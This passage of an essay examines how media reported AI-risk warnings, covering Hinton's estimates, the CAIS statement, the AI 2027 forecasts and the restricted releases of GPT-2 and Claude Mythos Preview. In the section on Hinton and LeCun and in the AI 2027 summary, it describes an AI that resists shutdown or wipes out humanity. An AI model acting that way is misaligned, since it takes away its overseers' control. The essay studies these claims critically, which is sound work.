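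Hinton was agreeing that someone else's number was reasonable, which is weaker than making a forecast, but his agreement still matters because the number covered a shorter period than before. If the risk were the same every year, a 10–20% chance over three decades would be roughly 3–7% in any one decade. A 10% chance within ten years is more alarming, although a headline writer could report it as no change or even a fall. The risk need not be spread evenly, but Hinton also told Newsnight that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026).

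That report put his doubts about the number in bold type, but its headline said that a 10% chance of wiping out humanity was not scaremongering. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) kept his caution in the text and most of it in the headline. However, NDTV's opening sentence and the British magazine Prospect both said he endorsed a risk of "more than" 10%, when he had endorsed 10%.

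Newsnight's own post on X opened with Derbyshire's restatement, Hinton's "Yes" and her exclamation. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) focused on her reaction and collected posts from viewers, including one saying that things were getting real "when the anchors are breaking character". Derbyshire's shock at the number spread, but The Poke's version of the exchange left out Hinton's caveat that nobody knows how to estimate the risk and that the number was little more than a guess.

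### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk four weeks after the news of Hinton's departure. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other societal ...". David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence because more people would agree to it than to a long letter. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". Columbia Journalism Review explained that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

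More than 100 professors of AI signed the statement, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did Bill Gates, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and experts on pandemics and nuclear disarmament.

Hinton's choices suggest Krueger was right. He told PBS that he had not signed the March open letter because its demand for a six-month pause was "completely unrealistic", though perhaps a sensible way to get media attention. He wanted companies to spend as much on controlling AI as on developing it, instead of about 1%. The May statement contained neither proposal, so he could sign it alongside people who had asked for the pause and people who were building the systems.

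The short text was also hard to misquote. Prakash had described the March letter as asking for a "ban" on the development of advanced AI, without mentioning the six-month limit. The May statement contained no time limit or figure that a reporter could omit or exaggerate, and printing it in full took less space than a summary would.

The Washington Post changed the statement's claim in its headline, "AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes". The statement ranks AI with nuclear war as a priority, but it doesn't say that the two risks are equally large. A government can reasonably give the same priority to a likely danger and to a much less likely one with worse consequences.

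The one-sentence statement was too short to explain how AI could cause extinction, how probable that is or what anyone should do about it. Readers who already doubted the danger found no argument to consider, only a list of signatories. Critics had to guess what remedy the signatories wanted.

### The company chiefs and their motives

The New York Times attributed the warning to "industry leaders", the Post to "tech leaders", and Ars Technica to "OpenAI execs". TechCrunch named Altman and "other AI giants". The Verge, however, put "top AI researchers" before the chief executives in its headline. Reporters had an obvious reason to emphasize executives, because a company chief who says his own industry could end humanity is more surprising than a professor who says so.

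Within days the coverage turned to why the executives had signed the statement. The Atlantic published an article titled "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy" on 2 June. Columbia Journalism Review summarised the charge that industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to look both all-powerful and responsible, while releasing harmful products ever faster. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, compared these leaders to people who shout "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and biased systems. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, objected to hearing about the danger from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies".

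Some critics suspected regulatory capture, in this case the use of regulation to keep out competitors. A large company can afford licences, audits and lawyers that a start-up cannot, so rules written in the name of safety may protect the firms that asked for them. Altman had asked Congress to regulate AI only two weeks earlier, which gave the suspicion some support. The statement proposed no rules, so it could not exclude anyone by itself, but it could make politicians more willing to accept rules the companies suggested later.

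The charge of commercial self-interest is much weaker against the academics. Hinton had just given up his position at Google, and Bengio was a university professor. In Fortune (2023), Bengio asked for rules that would burden the leading companies first, by having governments register them, track what they built and audit them. If a commercial interest were enough to dismiss an opinion, Yann LeCun's would have to be dismissed too, since he rejected the warnings while working for Meta.

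Hendrycks answered the complaint about distraction by calling bias, misinformation, malicious use and cyberattacks "important and urgent risks" too, and by saying that societies could manage several risks at once. Another reason for the statement, according to the text published with it, was that people still found it difficult to speak up about the most severe dangers. John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gave the signatories some support when he told Columbia Journalism Review that such warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and begin managing the technology.

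None of this fully explains why people who feared extinction kept building the systems. Hinton had told PBS that AI was too useful for anyone to stop, and that only its developers could run the experiments needed to learn how to control it. This position is coherent, but it depends on the companies doing that work, and by Hinton's own rough estimate they were spending 1% of their money on it.

### The "godfathers"

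Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the press has called them the godfathers of AI ever since. Hinton's own university, the University of Toronto, called its interview with him *The Godfather in Conversation*.

Fortune's article of 31 May 2023 shows how the nickname could turn a dispute about how machines behave into a story about three old friends, one of whom had broken with the others. It began by saying that the three godfathers "aren't thrilled" with the direction of AI and that the group was warning the industry to slow down. It then reported that they had been friends for more than thirty years, that Bengio felt lost and that Hinton was nervous. Much further down, it reported that LeCun had "resoundingly rejected" calls for delay.

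According to the headline, Bengio had "regrets over his life's work", the phrase Fortune had used about Hinton four weeks earlier. None of Bengio's quotes in the article mention regret. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging and that "you could say I feel lost", then immediately added that people must keep going and encourage others to think.

The nickname also lends Hinton authority. After CBS interviewed him on *60 Minutes*, Marcus wrote in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that he couldn't imagine a political interview "this soft and weakly researched", and that the programme had barely considered what the other side might say. Bender complained more broadly in Prospect that reporters marvel at industry insiders and put critics in a "sceptics box". Both are right that an eminent scientist's fears need testing like anyone else's,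 but critics have to test his argument, and part of the Prospect piece deals with Hinton's suspicion that AI may be conscious, which his warning does not require. He had told PBS that bringing in sentience "just clouds the issue".

Hinton and LeCun's technical disagreement is about whether an intelligent machine would have any reason to take control. In a 2019 Scientific American article, LeCun and a co-author argued that people expect clever machines to seek power because intelligence and dominance went together in primate evolution. Intelligence alone, they wrote, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". On this view, developers need not build that drive into a machine, so there is little reason to fear an accidental takeover.

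Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's claim that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody intends harm. A very capable system given an ordinary goal would work out intermediate steps, and some steps help with almost any goal, such as getting more computing power or making sure that nobody switches the system off. People who might switch it off would then be obstacles. LeCun's comparison with horns is a good answer to the idea that intelligence brings a lust for power, but it does not address Hinton's argument, which does not depend on such a drive.

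A defender of LeCun can reply that engineers choose an AI system's goals and can rule out dangerous steps in advance. The disagreement is then about whether engineers could do this reliably in a system more intelligent than themselves. Hinton told Newsnight that people still had to "figure out how to design it so that it won't want to" get rid of them.

Bengio also told the BBC that he feared what military bodies might do with AI, and his 20% estimate allowed for such misuse. LeCun may be right that machines have no drive to dominate, but some of the people who use them have that drive, so the danger of misuse remains.

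## The AI 2027 scenario and the reporting of its changing dates

Hinton's estimates mostly came without a deadline. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a warning with a date for almost every step. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the next few years of AI as a story, and in one of its two endings AI wipes out humanity. Nine months later newspapers were reporting that the authors had pushed their predicted date for the end of the world further into the future, but by November 2026 the lead author thought 2027 looked right after all.

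The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a New York Times column reprinted in Malaysia. Eli Lifland, one of his co-authors, ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean came from AI policy and safety research, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable.

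### What the authors predicted

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI systems to do AI research. During 2027, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating humans at every task. "AI 2027" calls this rapid recursive self-improvement an intelligence explosion. In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo about a dangerous system to the New York Times, which runs the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a committee to oversee the company. The story then splits into two endings. In one, people slow down and keep control. In the other, the race with China continues and AI kills everyone around 2030.

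Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote in their foreword that "much of this is guesswork", but also that superintelligence by the end of the decade was "strikingly plausible". The web version, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, describes the story as "one of many possible futures", but a few lines later says, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Critics may therefore fairly judge it as a forecast.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, but that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only about an 11% chance of coming true.

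Alexander explained the choice of year in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". While the group was writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the date by which he thought it had a 50% chance of happening, moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year, "and because it would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

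At publication, nobody in the group had a median forecast of 2027, the year in the title. Lifland's median was 2030 for a "superhuman coder" and 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

AI 2027 made the difference between its authors' most likely year and their median easy to miss. The year is in the title and the web address, and one passage describes the progress of 2027 as "roughly our median guess". The passage seems to be about how long the progress takes once it has begun, since the authors add that it could go about five times slower or faster, but a reporter could easily take it for a statement about the date. The authors added a note to the website only in November 2025, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

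### The most likely year and the median

In an invented example, a forecaster in 2025 divides 100% among the years in which AGI might arrive.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 82% |
| After 2035, or never | 18% | 100% |

The most likely year in her forecast, or the mode, is 2027. Her median is in 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The median is later because AGI can't arrive in the past but could take decades, which skews the forecast toward later years.

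A newspaper that writes "She predicts 2027" is right about the mode of her forecast, but she thinks it 80% likely that AGI will arrive in some other year or not at all. Reporting that she has moved the date can be even less accurate. If the newspaper reports 2027 this year and asks for her median next year, she will say 2029, and it can then report a two-year delay even though her forecast hasn't changed.

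She could also move five percentage points from 2028 to the years after 2035. Her median would then be 2030, but her most likely year would still be 2027. The median also changes as time passes. If 2026 ends without AGI, she has to remove that year's 5% and scale up the rest, which moves her median from autumn 2029 to January 2030, even though she has learned only that AGI didn't arrive in a year when she hardly expected it.

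### The "delay" of January 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, changed their forecasts during 2025 by more than the passing of time can explain. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, lists their median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, with records going back years.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
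|---|---|---|
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In November, Kokotajlo summed up his position as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The group released a new forecasting model at the end of December, and within days the press portrayed him as a doomsday prophet who had pushed back his date.

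Not all the headlines at publication had been alarming. The Star's gave no date, and the column described AI 2027 as "a detailed fictional scenario". The January headlines were cruder. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) carried the label "Doomer scenario", and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) appeared under the headline "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The Guardian kept the word "possible" in "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", but "delays" makes it sound as if Kokotajlo controls the timing.

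Inc. magazine ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". AI 2027 has two endings, and humanity is wiped out in only one of them, around 2030. The headline writer used the year of the scenario's intelligence explosion as the date of extinction.

The AI Futures Project complained that several papers had implied it was confident about 2027 and had compared its old most likely year with new medians, the mistake in the invented example above. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AI timeline* mentioned the uncertainty but called 2027 a "central estimate", which is closer to a median than to a mode. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not published its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In the comments under a repost of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of its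 authors told a reader that they had written to every publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied any error.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* contained most of these problems and also the information needed to correct them. It rightly described 2027 as the most likely year and quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". It then reported "about a three-year delay", with superintelligence now due in 2034, seven years after the date it had earlier given for superintelligence in the scenario. The 2034 figure probably came from the model's website, which at the time used Lifland's assumptions by default, not Kokotajlo's.

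The words in its headline came from Fazl Barez, a safety researcher at Oxford who had no part in AI 2027 and disagreed with its timeline. He had told the paper that AI could be the last technology humanity builds if nobody works out alignment and how to make the system safe. He called the likelihood of that "an open question". The headline omitted his condition and placed his warning "in 'doom timeline'".

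Newspapers correctly reported that the forecasters had become less alarmed about the near future, and the three-year figure they gave for the shift was roughly right. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. But the newspapers were wrong about the original forecast date and about how firmly anyone had held it.

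### Back towards 2027

In April 2026, however, the dates moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put Kokotajlo's around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033.

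The main evidence was METR's measure of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. The forecasters had assumed that this length doubled every five and a half months. After seeing newer models and METR's revised figures, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time to four months, and Lifland shortened his to four and a half.

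Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons simply keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Part of the revision therefore rested on his judgment of how capable an automated coder must be, which no measurement had settled.

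The group also compared the scenario with events, and in April it estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At 75%, progress that takes three months in the scenario takes four in reality, and the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. In August they also dropped some older predictions and changed how they scored others, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from the change in method.

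They also reported failures. The worst was their prediction of how much the public would care about AI, since the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no progress. In the story's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects. They thought this had not happened, because they would have heard about it. OpenBrain's real counterparts also seemed less secure than OpenBrain is in the story.

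Kokotajlo predicted the date of the automated coder in three ways, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the assumptions for all three himself, and he and his co-authors admitted that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". Lifland had the same evidence and still expected a later date. In an earlier explanation for the AI Futures Project, he guessed that their biggest disagreement outside the model's settings was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was heading.

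In November 2026 METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Kokotajlo changed his forecast again. Mother Jones quoted him as saying, "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". He added that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Journalists did not have to compress this statement, because he had already put it simply. He hedged with "seems" but gave no probability in the quoted words, and by saying "after all" he presented 2027 as a prediction he had made and then withdrawn, as the January headlines had.

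Other close observers of the evidence were less sure. The magazine noted that OpenAI's research, which used richer data, had found only a small increase in the rate of progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi disagreed with the AI Futures Project's latest update and put the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under".

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This wording is honestly hedged, but it gives readers only the early end of the range. A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance of AI beyond any human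 expert before 2029, and Erdil about 20%. A few paragraphs later, this became "Daniel, of course, expects superintelligence next year." Kokotajlo's own remark gave Patel some excuse, but the "before 2029" forecast also includes all of 2028.

### Does changing the date discredit the forecast?

Gary Marcus had called AI 2027 "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", The Independent reported. The revisions allow a simpler objection, that if a forecaster can say 2027, then 2030, then 2027 again, no event seems able to prove him wrong, and his dates are worthless as a guide.

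Forecasters ought to revise their dates when the evidence changes. Someone who learned that AI's time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and kept the same date, would be ignoring that evidence. Kokotajlo's record also doesn't fit the common complaint that predictions always stay ten years away. In November 2020 he gave about a 50% chance of passing a "point of no return" by 2030. If he had kept the date ten years away, he would now be saying 2036. His medians since then have all fallen between 2027 and the end of 2030, although the milestone has not always been exactly the same.

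But revising a forecast in both directions is not enough to show good judgment, because a person who overreacts to every piece of news will do that too. A careful forecaster should not be able to guess which way her next revision will go. If she expects next month's report to bring her date forward, she already has a reason to bring it forward today. The same reasoning supports thezvi's complaint about the people who changed their minds in November: "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" He thought they should have made many of these updates months earlier. That is a better criticism of Kokotajlo than pointing out that his date moved.

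To tell whether a forecaster is updating honestly or backing away from a failed forecast, outsiders need the old forecasts, with probabilities and fixed definitions, and the reasons for each change. The AI Futures Project has published much of this. Its table of past medians includes Kokotajlo's 2018 view, which it reconstructs as a median of about 2070. It has also graded its past predictions and identified the ones that were wrong. A forecaster trying to hide a failure would be unlikely to publish the table or the grades.

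Some of the group's changes are ones that a forecaster backing away from a prediction would also make. It replaced the "superhuman coder" with the "automated coder", a somewhat weaker milestone that AI should reach sooner. In August it announced that its forecasts would now assume AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. Its forecasters had not previously agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing development, which makes the earlier medians harder to compare. If governments or companies do slow development and AGI fails to arrive, the group can fairly say that its condition was not met, since it stated the condition in advance, but outsiders would find it harder to judge the forecast.

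Missing probabilities are a more common problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly falsified by the middle of 2027, but it also had to ask how likely the company thought the prediction was, since "we expect" suggests a probability above 50% without stating one. Kokotajlo's "will be happening in 2027 after all" also gives no probability.

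Forecasts of AI test scores can be checked sooner than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared such forecasts with the results and found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But two forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about AGI, because one has less confidence that the tests measure progress towards it. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. A good record of predicting test scores therefore counts in a forecaster's favour but doesn't confirm their date for AGI.

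Patel reported that Kokotajlo gave a probability of over 50% to AI beyond any human expert arriving before 2029, while Erdil gave it 20%. If it arrives by then, the result will favour Kokotajlo by more than 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour Erdil by more than 1.6 to 1, because he gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo gave it less than 50%. Neither ratio is large enough to show who is the better forecaster, so the many smaller predictions in AI 2027 are a better test of its authors than the year in the title.

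## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview, two models held back as dangerous

A warning about a finished model is easier to check than AI 2027, which describes systems that do not exist yet. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld a text generator called GPT-2, and in April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI said it feared that people would use its model to produce fake text, and Anthropic said it feared that people would use its model for cyberattacks. Neither company was predicting mass death or social collapse.

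Critics called both warnings hype. They could have meant any of three complaints, each of which needs its own evidence: that the company gained from the warning, that the danger wasn't real, or that the headlines claimed more than the company had.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, the model would continue it, sometimes coherently for a page or more. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it would release only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk.

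OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment, admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and said that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and that, even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable text only about half the time.

Over the next nine months OpenAI published larger and larger versions, a process it called staged release. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full size and the May version about a quarter. A version half the full size followed in August, and the complete model in November. OpenAI wanted to give people time to study each version's effects before it released the next.

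Some researchers saw the announcement as a bid for publicity. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019) that the company had put out "a puffy press release" about a language model, after which the world "promptly lost its mind". IEEE Spectrum also reported complaints about self-promotion. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance under embargo. The Next Web considered this normal practice, but it helps explain why so many alarming stories appeared on the same day. The site suggested that the headlines should have read "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator". That headline would have been accurate, but it omits the most unusual part of the news, that an AI laboratory had refused to publish its own model.

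OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been easier to generate and that researchers had to consider how people might misuse what they released. Melanie Mitchell called one "too dangerous to release" headline "overwrought" but found GPT-2's text "astoundingly humanlike".

### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

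Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later helped to found Anthropic. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Anthropic claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated testing tools had reached five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wrote that the consequences "could be severe".

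Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Their task was to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the general public, but it hoped eventually to release models of the same class with safeguards that blocked the most dangerous outputs. By October it was offering vetted security professionals three levels of access to its models, including a successor, Mythos 5.1.

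Within about two weeks of the announcement, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes his summary of the sales pitch, which began with "we have built a bomb" and ended by offering a bomb shelter for $100 million. The day after the launch, Gary Marcus had written in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, later made the same charge against the whole industry, including the Anthropic researchers who warned of extinction that September.

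### What the companies gained

OpenAI gained attention and used the announcement to recruit, telling readers excited about language models that it was hiring. But it did not sell GPT-2, and in November 2019 it released the full model for free.

Anthropic had a more direct commercial interest. A model that finds thousands of flaws in other people's software is alarming, but many companies would also pay for it, and Anthropic had published the price. Anthropic may also have had a political interest. MeriTalk reported that the company was in two legal disputes with the US government while discussing the model's cyber abilities with US officials. A company in that position benefits from appearing important to national security.

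The restriction also had costs for Anthropic, which could not sell the model to most of its customers and donated $4 million to open-source organisations in addition to the free use. Altman's joke implied that Anthropic was charging its partners $100 million, when it was offering them that amount in credits. But credits valued at Anthropic's own prices may have cost it much less than $100 million to provide, and free use is a common way to win customers. Altman had his own interest in the matter, since he ran a competing company and was promising broader access to its models.

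Both companies therefore gained something, Anthropic probably more. But a warning can be true even when the company giving it profits from it.

### Whether people misused GPT-2

By August 2019 OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had published, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. When it released the full model in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had not seen anyone do it. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

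This is an imperfect test of the warning, because OpenAI was still withholding the full model while it looked for misuse. But the half-size version had been public since August and was almost as convincing. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave its text a credibility score of 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for the full model. Five other groups had also reproduced the full model by August. Some people who wanted to misuse a model like GPT-2 therefore had the means, and OpenAI still found no strong evidence that they had.

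OpenAI had warned only that people could misuse the model, and its partners confirmed that they could. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. But the harm OpenAI feared did not visibly follow in those nine months. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as text generators grew more reliable and coherent. That prediction concerns better models, so GPT-2's record can't refute it.

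### What outsiders found when they tested Mythos Preview

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute's task was to check whether the model was a real advance, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

The main test in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was a simulated attack on a corporate network. A model had to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had ever finished, and the next best, Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In May the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for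 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Results published | 32-step attack completed | Second simulated attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | never |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | never |

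With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be due to chance. The second simulation is better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because no model had completed it before.

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. The institute had told the model to attack and had given it network access. Nobody was defending the networks, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. These limits support the first of Marcus's three reasons for calling the announcement overblown. He had argued that Anthropic also made the model's job easier than it would be in real life, by switching off a protection called sandboxing, and that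 the result was a proof of concept, not an immediate threat.

His second reason was that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview did, though he conceded that they had done so on a simplified version of the task. Recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

Third, he argued that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. Newport made a similar point in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, where he described the rise from Opus 4.6's 66.6% to Mythos Preview's 83.1% on a cybersecurity test as "solid incremental progress". That rise also cut the share of failed tasks by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, and the test's maximum of 100% limits how many more points any model can gain.

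Marcus returned to the argument in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Citing a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, he wrote that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure of general ability. According to Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam found that Mythos was well above the trend for Anthropic's models, but only because those had lagged behind OpenAI's. Compared with the whole industry, Naam found, it was narrowly ahead and did not show an acceleration. Others disputed the analysis, and Benjamin Todd noted that on Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos seemed to show about six months of progress in only 2.2 months.

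Marcus may be right about general ability, but Anthropic's warning was about cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests into a separate index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Marcus himself wrote that Mythos was "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors".

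A model can also be exactly on trend and still be dangerous. A river rising at a steady ten centimetres an hour will still flood the homes beside it once it passes the top of its bank. Evidence about the trend is relevant to Anthropic's claim of a "leap" in ability, but not to the claim that the model was now better than nearly all human experts.

In the same article, Marcus objected that the graph causing the panic, METR's chart of time horizons, counted a model as successful if it completed a task half the time. This is a sensible objection to using AI for work that has to be right, but it matters less for attacks, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, the rate in the April test, four attempts would give about a 76% chance of at least one success. In a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

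The AI Security Institute's measure of time horizons also uses a stricter standard, an 80% success rate. In February the institute had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each estimated to take a human expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, and the institute did not know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

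Anthropic's claim about finding new flaws is harder to assess than its claim about exploiting them. Epoch AI found that the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model did better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, by contrast, considered it as good as elite security researchers.

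Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's cyber abilities were not just "hype". The evidence supports this conclusion about the model's ability to exploit flaws and attack weak networks. It is much less clear that the model was a large advance in finding flaws, and the institute's tests do not show how much damage it could do to a well-defended company.

### "Too dangerous to release"

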